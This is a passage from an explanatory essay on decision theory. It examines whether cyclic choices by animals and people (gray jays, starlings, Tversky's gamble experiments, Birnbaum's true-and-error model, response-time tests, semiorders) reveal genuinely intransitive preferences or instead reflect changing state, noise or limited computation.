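Twelve semi-tame gray jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario, took part in a test of transitivity. Gray jays store food for the winter. In the test, each bird had to hop into one of two wire-mesh tubes to fetch raisins. Option a was one raisin 28 cm inside the tube, b was two raisins at 42 cm, and c was three at 56 cm. A jay presumably feels less safe further in, so it had to accept more danger to get more food. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options.

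All 12 jays took a over b and b over c, in each case more than half the time. If their ranking were stable, they should also have favoured a over c. None did so to a statistically significant degree, and five took c more often than a, completing a choice cycle. The evidence for a cycle in any one bird is weak, because with 12 birds tested, even the jay that took c most often (68% of the time) might have done so by chance. But the failure to favour a over c was common to the whole group. One explanation is that a jay accepts more danger only for a large enough gain, and that two extra raisins are enough but one is not. Mr. S treated rank and salary much as the jays treated danger and raisins.

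A change of state explains these results less well. The experimenter used all six possible orders of the three tests, with two birds for each, so any effect of growing food stores should roughly even out across the group, though it could still have affected individual birds. The amounts of food the jays collected also fit this explanation poorly. If birds take more risks when they have gathered less, the jays should have been boldest when choosing between a and b, where they averaged about 1.3 raisins per visit, compared with just over 2 in each of the other tests. But they took the safer option 71% of the time in that test, and only 48% of the time when choosing between a and c.

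*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) re-examined another experiment with jays. One group first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while a second group chose between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three raisins deeper inside another. The second group took the three raisins more often. The birds' state explains this more plausibly than a bias in how they judged value, because the first group had already hoarded about 62 raisins per bird and the second only 25, so the second group had more to gain by taking a risk.

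Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on European starlings, using decoys, which are inferior options added to a choice between two better ones. If an animal has a stable ranking, a decoy should not change its preference between the other two. Decoy effects differ from choice cycles, but researchers had read both as signs of irrationality, and a change of state can produce either.

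The starlings chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short wait. Both meals gave half a unit of food per second of waiting, and the decoys gave a quarter. But the birds also had to wait 60 seconds between feeding opportunities, which made the large meal better overall. For example, five units after 10 seconds come to 0.071 units per second over the whole 70 seconds, while two units after 4 seconds come to 0.031 over 64. For the same reason, one of the two decoys left the birds better fed than the other.

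The researchers compared each bird's preference for the large meal when it had been eating more and when it had been eating less. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if intake had no effect.

| Condition | Difference in preference |
|---|---|
| No decoys, but extra food imitates their effect on intake | Yes (p < 0.008) |
| Decoys, with intake left to differ | Nearly significant (p = 0.06) |
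| Decoys, with extra food to equalise intake | None detected (p = 0.68) |

In the first two conditions, the birds preferred the large meal more strongly when they had eaten less. A decoy seemed to produce irrational choices when the researchers compared birds that had eaten different amounts, but it had no detectable effect when the birds had eaten the same amount.

Each group in the decoy experiments had only six birds, so the null result in the third condition is weak evidence by itself. The first condition is more convincing, because extra food changed the birds' preferences with no decoy present. The group whose intake was left to differ also provides evidence, because its preference for the large meal grew faster over a session in the treatment that gave less food (p = 0.006).

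Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that an animal's state explains every inconsistency in its choices. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey named Ada whose choices among foods formed several cycles while she was sated. A difference between hunger and fullness cannot explain these cycles, because she was sated for all the choices in them. But Ada faced each pair of foods only about twice, and a sated monkey may not care much which food it gets, so some of the cycles could be due to chance.

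### When the offer is news

An agent's information often changes in obvious ways, as when Mr. S learns that his rent will rise, but an offer can also give the agent new information. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, retell an example of Sen's in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, then decides to stay at home when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. The tea is the same, but the guest has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

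Animals may learn from offers too, if the food they can see now is a sign of what they will find later. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that an animal can then violate transitivity because it is maximising its fitness. In the paper's model, an option the animal doesn't take can still matter because it insures against a run of bad luck.

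In a simplified example with invented numbers, an animal has to survive for two days. It starts well fed, but one day without food leaves it weak, and a second kills it. There are three possible feeding sites. Two are on offer today, and the animal expects the same two tomorrow.

- X has no predators and gives a 25% chance of finding food each day.
- Y carries a 20% risk of death from predators each day. If the animal escapes them, it has a 60% chance of finding food.
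- Z carries the same risk as Y, but with a 90% chance of finding food.

The table shows the animal's chance of surviving both days for each first choice, assuming it makes the best possible choice on the second day.

| Sites on offer | First choice and chance of survival | Alternative | Animal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X: 61.0% | Y: 63.4% | Y |
| Y and Z | Y: 61.4% | Z: 63.4% | Z |
| Z and X | Z: 77.8% | X: 79.0% | X |

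The animal takes Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which is a choice cycle. Z beats Y because it has more food and no more danger. The other two choices depend on what happens if the animal goes hungry on the first day. If its fallback is Y, it has only a 48% chance of surviving the second day (0.8 × 0.6), so starting at X is too risky. If its fallback is Z, the chance is 72% (0.8 × 0.9), so it can start at X and leave Z for the second day. If it finds food at X, it can safely stay there on the second day, so its total chance of survival is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.79.

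McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found a similar effect in an animal that maximises its rate of food gain. Huneman and Martens illustrate the effect with three foods and an animal that has 20 units of time. Food A provides 20 units of energy and takes all 20 units of time to eat, B provides 8 and takes 5, and C provides 18 and takes 10. A and C soon disappear, but B stays if it was there at the start. No new food arrives.

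The animal takes B over A, because four helpings of B provide 32 units of energy and A provides 20. It takes C over B, because C followed by two helpings of B provides 34. But when B is unavailable, it takes A over C, because C alone provides only 18. An observer who records only the first meal will see a cycle, but Huneman and Martens conclude that the animal's preferences are consistent. It ranks whole sequences of meals, worth 34, 32, 20 and 18 units, and always picks the best one available.

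### A change in ultimate wants

In all these cases, what the agent ultimately wants stays the same. Suppose instead that Mr. S is an assistant professor who comes to care only about prestige, and pays $25 to become a full professor. He then comes to care mainly about money, and pays $25 to return to the better-paid assistant post. He is back where he started and $50 poorer. If he had also wanted, for a time, whatever the associate post offered, his choices could have formed a full cycle.

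Mr. S never has conflicting preferences at any one time, so he has no preference cycle, and his inconsistency is only apparent. What he wants at one time does conflict with what he wants at another, but this resembles a conflict between two people. If one colleague cares about prestige and another about money, neither is inconsistent.

The loss of $50 does not show that Mr. S's preferences were inconsistent at any one time. If both changes happened within an hour, he got nothing from being a full professor, and in either mood he would rather have kept his original post and his money. But two people with consistent preferences can waste money in the same way. Suppose two colleagues share an office, and each pays a porter to move the desk to the place they prefer. The desk ends up where it began, and both have paid.

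Whether Mr. S made a mistake depends on what he expected. If he had no idea that his wants would change, each payment was reasonable when he made it. If he knew that he would reverse the first move within the hour, he should have seen that his first $25 would buy him nothing. That would be bad planning, but it would not make his preferences cyclic. If he expected to spend a year as a full professor before reversing the move, the $25 might have been well spent.

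One way to tell a change in ultimate wants from the other two changes is to ask the agent for instructions in advance. Before dinner, the diner can order coffee for afterwards. Mr. S can leave instructions to move him to a better-paid post if his rent goes up. But while he cares only about prestige, he will not ask for an assistant post next month, even if he knows he will want it by then. The method can fail because people may not predict correctly how they will feel when hungry or short of money.

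### Keeping the agent the same

An observer can infer a preference cycle only by holding fixed the agent's state, its ultimate wants and its information, including what it expects to be offered next. If that isn't possible, repeating the choices can at least narrow the possible explanations. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, then A over B and B over C again. A single lasting change cannot explain all five choices, because at least three consecutive choices must have come before the change or after it, and any three consecutive choices here form a cycle. If the pattern continues for seven choices, two lasting changes cannot explain it either. This reasoning assumes that none of the choices was a random slip, and it doesn't rule out a state like hunger that keeps coming and going.

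Repetition is less helpful when the agent learns from being tested. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to try them. The trials that teach an animal about its options also feed it, and they may change what it expects to find later. In the two-day example, an animal that has seen site Z vanish has reason to doubt that Z will be there tomorrow. It may then stop taking X over Z, which would end the cycle.

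Using a new animal for each pair of options avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose three animals rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's choices form a cycle although every animal has transitive preferences. Researchers can sometimes rule out this explanation. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a cycle among three odours in a small worm, and finds that differences between individual worms did not cause it.

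People can also learn from being tested. Someone who has paid for three swaps and got the original item back may notice this and refuse the next offer. The refusal is evidence of what they prefer now, but it doesn't show whether they had a preference cycle before the test made them think about it.

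## Telling a preference cycle from random variation

A person offered the same options repeatedly does not always choose the same one. Someone who chooses between two similar gambles 20 times may pick one 13 times and the other seven times. Some of these choices may be mistakes. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) lists misreading the problem, forgetting the decision and pressing the wrong button, among other causes. But a person's choices can also vary without any mistake. Their taste for risk may change from minute to minute, or they may be indifferent and pick a gamble only because most experiments don't let them say so.

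The inference from choice cycles to preference cycles assumes that the agent's wants stay the same (premise 2) and that the choices are not random slips (premise 3). A fluctuating taste or a slip breaks one of these premises, but an observer sees the same scatter of choices in either case, so researchers have mostly studied the two together. Since the 1960s, they have argued about whether anyone can tell this scatter from a preference cycle.

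### Random utility

A random utility model describes an agent that has a utility for each option but adds a random amount to each utility whenever it chooses. It takes x over y when

u(x) + ε_x > u(y) + ε_y,

where the random amounts ε_x and ε_y each average zero. If u(x) is 5 and u(y) is 4, the agent will usually take x, but it will take y whenever the random amounts favour y by more than 1. We can write p(x, y) for the probability that it takes x when offered x or y.

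If the noise is symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to favour x by any given amount as to favour y by that amount, the agent takes x at least half the time whenever u(x) is at least as high as u(y). Its majority choices then reveal how it ranks the options by utility, so they must be transitive. If the agent takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also takes A over C at least half the time. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity, and an observer can check it for any agent that will answer the same question repeatedly, including a language model.

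An agent can violate the condition without ever having a preference cycle. Suppose an agent has three rankings of x, y and z, which from best to worst are xyz, yzx and zxy. They might reflect three moods or three objectives. Before each choice, the agent picks one of the rankings at random, with equal probability, and follows it.

| Ranking drawn | x or y | y or z | z or x |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | x | y | x |
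| yzx | y | y | z |
| zxy | x | z | z |
| Share taking the first option | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent chooses x over y two times in three, and does the same for y over z and z over x. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although every ranking it draws is transitive. If it draws a new ranking for each choice, it will make all three of these choices in 8 rounds out of 27 on average, more than twice as often as someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

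*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student named Jim whose adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library as a meeting place 20 times out of 30. She also chooses the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, 20 times out of 30 each. Jim doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. He could have worked this out by sorting her choices by day. If nobody records what an agent's rankings depend on, the observer has only the overall percentages.

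### Tversky's gambles

In the best-known experiment on cyclic choice, the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing (*Intransitivity of Preferences*, 1969).

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

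Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the chances for neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and distant ones by their chances. This rule of thumb must produce a cycle somewhere among gambles a to e.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back only the eight who showed signs of the expected pattern. They came once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the 10 pairs, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their answers. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's calculation the violations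 were statistically significant for five. All the violations were in the predicted direction. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they said they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that Tversky had used a standard test that does not work when a hypothesis sets limits on probabilities, such as "at least one half", and the data fall outside those limits. The best-fitting probabilities then lie exactly on a limit, and the usual tables give the wrong answer. Regenwetter and colleagues also found that the correction attracted little notice, with fewer than 25 citations over 20 years, compared with more than 600 for Tversky's paper. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again supported Tversky, but the explanations it compared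 did not include an agent that switches between rankings. Such an agent can violate weak stochastic transitivity by any margin up to two choices in three, so better statistics could not have settled whether the violations showed a preference cycle.

### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues proposed using a condition that an agent always satisfies if it draws transitive rankings at random and follows them without error. Consider the choices of x over y, y over z and z over x. A ranking without ties cannot agree with all three, because they form a cycle. It cannot disagree with all three either, because the opposite choices also form a cycle. Every ranking therefore agrees with one or two of them, and however often the agent draws each ranking,

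1 ≤ p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. (Researchers often write the upper limit in the equivalent form p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.) The agent with three rankings scores exactly 2, the most the condition allows. An agent with a preference cycle and no noise would score 3.

Another adviser in the story of Jim takes the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim considers switching to this more sensible adviser. But no mixture of rankings can produce them. A mixture that matched the first two rates would rank the alumni centre below the library at most 10% of the time and the library below the coffee shop at most 10% of the time, so it would rank the alumni centre above the coffee shop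 at least 80% of the time, not 70%. Equivalently, the adviser's probabilities around the cycle total 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and the total for a mixture of rankings can't exceed 2.

With up to five options, a mixture of rankings can explain an agent's choice probabilities if and only if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequality. Tversky's participant described above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. As proportions, these add up to 2.15, which exceeds the limit of 2. This person violated six of the 20 limits that apply to five gambles. But each percentage comes from only 20 choices, and an agent at the edge of what the condition allows would produce violations this large by chance about a third of the time. Six of the eight participants violated at least one limit, but only one did so significantly. Since Tversky had picked these eight out of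 18 for their apparent cycles, a single significant result is weak evidence.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 people not selected in this way. They used an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a third set with prizes such as paperbacks and film rentals. Each person made a choice from every pair 20 times. Of the 54 data sets, two violated the triangle inequality significantly, and both came from the same person. Chance alone would produce about that many violations at the usual 5% threshold.

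They also checked whether their test could detect violations by simulating data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce. The test rejected 76.6% of these sets. But they drew the probabilities evenly from the whole range of possibilities, so many were probably far from any that a mixture of rankings could produce. The test would more easily miss someone whose choices are usually transitive but occasionally cyclic.

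The same method gave a different result for the 12 gray jays that chose among raisins at different depths in a tube. Four of the birds significantly violated the triangle inequality. Such a violation is better evidence of inconsistency than how often a bird took the deepest raisins over the nearest, because the inequality uses all three pairs of options. If a bird nearly always takes a over b and b over c, it should nearly always take a over c, so taking c even half the time would be too often.

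Choices can vary greatly without forming cycles. *Transitivity of Preferences* gave later researchers a way to measure variability and cycles separately. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this method to patients with damage to the front of the brain, who chose 15 times between the two items in each pair drawn from a set of five.

Counting the cycles in someone's choices is simpler but can be misleading. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers to smaller ones among the whole numbers from 0 to 101, except that they prefer 0 to 2. Their preferences contain one cycle of three numbers (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If the exception is instead 0 over 101, there are 100 such cycles, one for each number in between. Yet in both cases, reversing one preference would remove every cycle.

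### Separating errors from changes of mind

The triangle inequality allows an agent's ranking to change but assumes that the agent never makes mistakes. Birnbaum shows that mistakes can cause violations. Suppose an agent always ranks A above B and B above C, but makes mistakes in 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. It has the same choice percentages as the second adviser, and its total of 2.1 violates the inequality even though its ranking is transitive and never changes.

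Agents with preference cycles can also pass the test. An agent might spend a third of its time with the cycle x over y, y over z and z over x, a third with the reverse cycle, and a third with the ranking xyz. It would then choose x over y two-thirds of the time, y over z two-thirds of the time and z over x one-third of the time. These figures satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though the agent has cyclic preferences two-thirds of the time. The cycles go undetected because the figures don't show which choices the agent made together.

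Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses that information. The agent faces each pair twice in a session short enough that its preferences probably stay the same. If its two answers differ, one of them must be an error. When it makes errors at a rate e, its answers differ with probability

2e(1 − e),

because it can be wrong the first time and right the second, or the other way round. If the answers differ 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%.

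An observer who knows the error rates can calculate how often a transitive agent would produce a cycle by mistake. If an agent ranks x above y and y above z, and its error rate is 10% for every pair, it will choose x over y, y over z and z over x twice in a session less than 1% of the time. To do so, it must get the choice between x and z wrong twice. If the cycle repeats much more often than this, errors cannot explain it. The full model estimates an error rate for each of the three pairs and how often the agent has each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles. The observer then tests whether the model fits significantly worse without those two patterns.

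Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied the model to an experiment on 100 people. In that experiment, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used gambles such as these, in which the three prizes are equally likely:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna reported that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after considering explanations that combine transitive preferences with chance.

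Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets of gambles, but they ran in the opposite direction to the one the likelier-winner rule predicts. With the gambles above, 26 of the 100 people made the opposite cycle both times they faced the three pairs, and nobody made the likelier-winner cycle both times. Independent errors are a poor explanation. Every transitive ranking disagrees with the cycle about at least one pair, so a person with transitive preferences would have to get that pair wrong twice to make the cycle both times. For 26% of people to do so, the error rate would have to be about 51%, because the chance of two errors is the error rate squared. Birnbaum's model estimated that 51% of people had this preference cycle, but the exact figure is doubtful because the model fitted these data poorly.

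Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis largely agreed with the original results. Butler accepted that the evidence was stronger for the opposite cycle. The gambles also resembled an older design known to produce cycles in that direction, Butler explained, so the experimenters had not predicted which kind would prevail. Butler objected more strongly to Birnbaum's earlier suggestion that such violations might be like friction in physics, real but a distraction from the main principles. Butler noted that the prisoner's dilemma is only one of 78 types of simple two-player game, yet social scientists would understand much less if they had dismissed it.

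These results did not show whether a few people cycle regularly or many do so occasionally. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum therefore gave 24 students four of the same sets of gambles. The students completed 30 short sessions within two hours and faced each pair of gambles twice per session, making 60 choices per pair. Birnbaum left out two students who seemed to answer at random. For 20 of the remaining 22, the most common pattern was transitive. But seven showed significant evidence of preference cycles at least some of the time, and one of them appeared to have a cycle about 95% of the time.

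The clearest case is a student who at first made mostly transitive choices on two of the sets, then began to follow the likelier-winner cycle. In each of the last eight sessions, this student made that cycle both times on all four sets, for a total of 64 cycles in a row. Someone drawing a new transitive ranking for each choice would make a given cycle less than a third of the time, so they would almost never make 64 in succession. Yet in one set, over the whole experiment, the student chose X over Y 45% of the time, Y over Z every time and Z over X 33% of the time. These proportions add up to 1.78, which comfortably satisfies the triangle inequality.

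The study also undermines an assumption of the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, that each choice is a separate random draw. The students gave different answers to the same question 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% across sessions. For 21 of the 22 students, two answers to the same question tended to differ more often when more sessions separated them. This suggests that preferences often drift gradually.

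But people may repeat an answer that they would not stand by. Birnbaum included a choice between two gambles that depended on the same draw of a coloured marble. One paid $10, $10 or $7 and the other $12, $12 or $8, so the second paid more whatever the colour. Two students, who gave the same answer on 99% of repeated questions, took the worse gamble every time. They had probably settled on taking the gamble with the narrower range of prizes, and it is hard to believe that they wanted less money. The model counts their answers as true preferences because it treats only random variation as error.

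### What response times add

The tests so far use only the agent's choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, also use how long each choice took. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people are slower and make more mistakes when two things are hard to tell apart. The same holds when people choose between options they value almost equally. If noise causes a choice cycle, at least one of its choices should therefore tend to be slow.

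Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran a rough first test of this idea on data from two earlier experiments. They counted a person's choices within a pair as fast if their average time was below that person's median. The choices were all fast in 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in one experiment and 90% in the other.

The exact method starts from a strength-of-preference function v(x, y), which is positive if the agent prefers x to y, negative if the agent prefers y to x, and zero if the agent is indifferent. Swapping the options changes the sign, so v(y, x) = −v(x, y). For an agent with a utility function, we can set v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), which makes cycles impossible. But in general v(x, y), v(y, z) and v(z, x) can all be positive, so the method does not assume transitivity.

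At each choice, noise changes the strength of preference to some momentary value V = v(x, y) + ε. The agent takes x if V is positive and y if V is negative, and it answers faster the further V is from zero. Let F(x, y)(t) be the proportion of its choices of x over y that take no longer than time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the agent prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if the following holds at every time t from zero onwards:

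p(x, y)F(x, y)(t) ≥ p(y, x)F(y, x)(t).

An agent prefers x to y if, for every time t, it is at least as likely to take x within t as to take y within t. When t is very long, this just means that the agent takes x at least half the time. The preference is strict if, for some t, the agent is also more likely to take x than y within that time.

The shorter deadlines matter because an agent can choose x more often and still prefer y on average. Suppose an agent takes x 60% of the time, always with a momentary strength of 1, and y 40% of the time, always with a strength of 4. The average value of V is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so on average the agent prefers y. Its choices of y are also faster. If we set a short enough deadline, we will see only choices of y, and the condition for preferring x fails.

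The proof generalises this. Since stronger preferences give faster answers, each deadline corresponds to some strength s, and the agent meets the deadline when V is at least s or at most −s. The condition therefore means that, for every s, V is at least as likely to be s or more as it is to be −s or less. But the average of V equals

∫₀^∞ [Prob(V ≥ s) − Prob(V ≤ −s)] ds,

and if the expression in brackets is never negative, the average cannot be negative either. The noise averages zero, so the average of V is v(x, y), which must then be zero or more. We don't need to know how long a preference of a given strength takes, only that a stronger one takes less time.

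The method can also identify the agent with three rankings. If its first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, it prefers x to y by 1 in two of the rankings and y to x by 2 in the other. It therefore chooses x twice as often but chooses y faster, so the condition for preferring x fails.

One of the two earlier experiments, by Kalenscher and colleagues in 2010, used gambles that ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400, in experimental currency. Each gamble's prize was $25 smaller than the one before, and its chance of winning was 3 percentage points higher. Two participants made similar-looking cycles, shown here with each gamble named by its prize.

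| Participant | Majority choice | Share of choices | Do response times confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $500 over $475 | 55% | Yes |
| 26 | $475 over $450 | 80% | Yes |
| 26 | $450 over $500 | 60% | No |
| 27 | $400 over $425 | 65% | Yes |
| 27 | $425 over $450 | 90% | Yes |
| 27 | $450 over $400 | 60% | Yes |

Participants 26 and 27 both violated weak stochastic transitivity, and each completed the cycle with a 60% majority. For participant 26, the $500 gamble was ahead of the $450 gamble at some deadlines, so the last preference remains uncertain and noise may have caused the cycle. For participant 27, the $450 gamble was ahead of the $400 gamble at every deadline, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the cycle is genuine.

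They applied the method to everyone in both experiments. In the other experiment, by Davis-Stober and colleagues in 2015, 60 participants made 960 choices each. In the table, a loop is any group of three or more options arranged in a circle, whichever way the person's preferences run. A loop is fully revealed if the method establishes every preference between neighbours. The percentages are averages across participants.

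| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Pairs with a revealed preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Loops fully revealed | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Fully revealed loops that were intransitive | 19.24% | 13.83% |

### How much noise the method rules out

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences can explain a cycle like participant 27's, "no matter how noise is modeled". Their method allows for more kinds of noise than the earlier tests, including a different error rate for each pair and a ranking that changes with every choice, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions about how noise and response times work.

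The most important assumption is that a stronger preference always gives a faster choice. The agent described earlier, which draws one of three rankings, might look up its answer in a list and take the same time whatever the options. It would then choose x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each, and each of these choices would be ahead at every deadline. The method would report a preference cycle, although the agent only ever follows transitive rankings. Something similar could happen if a person's mood affected both their speed and their choice, for example if feeling bold made them answer faster and take bigger risks. Plenty of evidence shows that hard choices are slower on average, but the method needs more than this because it has to rank a person's individual choices between the same two options by strength.

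The next assumption is that noise averages zero. The noise need not be symmetric, which is an advance on weak stochastic transitivity. But the method can separate preferences only from random error, not from systematic error. If someone always misjudges the size of one black sector when it is next to another, the error adds the same amount to V on every occasion, and the method counts it as part of the preference.

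The last assumption is that the range of V has no gaps. In the simplest version of the example, the agent with three rankings violates this assumption because its V for x and y is always 1 or −2. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge this and fill the gap by adding another random amount to each strength. The agent is then indifferent on average between any two options, and the condition must fail for at least one pair. This assumption matters least because the averaging argument works without it.

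The theorem also concerns exact probabilities, whereas the experiments give only 12 or 20 choices per pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimate smooth distributions from these response times and check whether one option leads throughout, without a margin for sampling error. Suppose someone is indifferent and tosses a coin for each of 20 choices, and their speed is unrelated to the result. If we order the choices from fastest to slowest and ignore the smoothing, one option will be level or ahead throughout about 35% of the time by luck. When this happens in all three pairs, a quarter of the resulting patterns will be cycles. Both percentages in the table are lower than that, but they also include longer loops, in which luck would produce fewer cycles. The overall percentages therefore cannot show by themselves that anyone has cyclic preferences.

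The particular cycles people made are better evidence, because chance would produce each possible cycle about equally often. In the data from Davis-Stober and colleagues, the most common cycle of three involved an 11/24 chance of $20.35, a 10/24 chance of $21.62 and a 9/24 chance of $22.89. People took the first over the second and the second over the third, each time accepting a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but they took the third over the first. This cycle appeared in 28 of the 48 cases in which the method revealed all three preferences, whereas coin tossing would produce it in about one case in eight. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues picked out the most frequent cycles, so we would expect some excess, but hardly one this large. Something other than chance produced it, which could be a preference cycle or a shortcut that people used in the same way each time.

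## Cycles produced by limited computation

To infer a preference cycle from a choice cycle, an observer must also assume that the agent worked out correctly which option it prefers (premise 4). This premise fails if the agent has one consistent aim but cannot calculate which option serves it best. Every real agent is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and computing power. Unlike random slips, its miscalculations may not average out when the question is repeated, because a rule of thumb can give the same wrong answer every time.

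### Differences too small to notice

Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. A café pours 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected the usual assumption that indifference is transitive because people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities. Luce's alternative is the semiorder, which adds a threshold δ to the utility function:

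x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

If neither option beats the other by more than δ, the agent treats them as equal. Strict preference remains transitive, because if x beats y by more than δ and y beats z by more than δ, then x beats z by more than 2δ. A semiorder therefore contains no preference cycle. But an agent that has to choose between options it treats as equal can still produce a cycle of choices. Suppose three cups contain 1, 1.4 and 1.8 cubes of sugar, and a drinker who prefers less sugar notices only differences of more than half a cube. She always takes the first cup over the third. If she tosses a coin for each of the other two pairs, then a quarter of the time she will take the third over the second and the second over the first, which completes a cycle.

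The cycle becomes regular if the agent turns to a second feature whenever the options are close on the first. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder, and Tversky designed his gambles to elicit it. Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of a buyer who compares cars by price first but ignores differences under $1,000. When the prices are that close, she takes the safer car if the safety ratings differ by more than one star.

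| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

She takes A over B because the $400 difference in price is too small to count and A is safer by 1.5 stars. She takes B over C for the same reason, since the $800 difference is also too small to count and B is safer. But she takes C over A without looking at safety, because the $1,200 difference is large enough to count.

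A buyer with a consistent aim can make these choices. Suppose she wants the best value, and would decide that a star is worth $600 if she thought it through. Then A is better than B by $500, B is better than C by $100, and A is better than C by $600. Her only mistake is to take C over A. If a star is worth $300 instead, C is the best of the three, and her mistake is to take B over C. If she has a consistent strict ranking, the cycle proves that she made at least one mistake, but it doesn't show which choice was wrong.

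Thorstad gives a second example, where the aim is beyond dispute. Someone has to judge which of two cities is larger, using clues such as whether a city has an airport. She goes through the clues from most to least reliable and stops when one city is ahead by two. The table gives each city's score on five clues.

| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
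| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

City C beats A on the first two clues, so she stops there and judges C larger. B loses to C on the first clue but wins the next three, so she judges B larger than C. A loses to B on the second clue but wins the last three, so she judges A larger than B. If she bets on these judgments, her bets will form a cycle, even though she wants only to win and the populations of three cities cannot form a cycle.

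### Discarding the weaker signal

A different kind of shortcut operates while a person is still adding up the evidence. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, proposed that people compare two options one feature at a time and give less weight to whichever option is worse on that feature. They call this selective integration. Leaving out noise and the fading of earlier evidence, the running total for option A after feature t is

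Y_A(t) = Y_A(t − 1) + g × A(t),

where A(t) is A's score on that feature. The weight g is 1 if A has the higher score and 1 − w if it has the lower one. At w = 0 the person adds up everything, and at w = 1 the person ignores the lower score completely.

Take three holidays that score equally well overall.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Expense | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |
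| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

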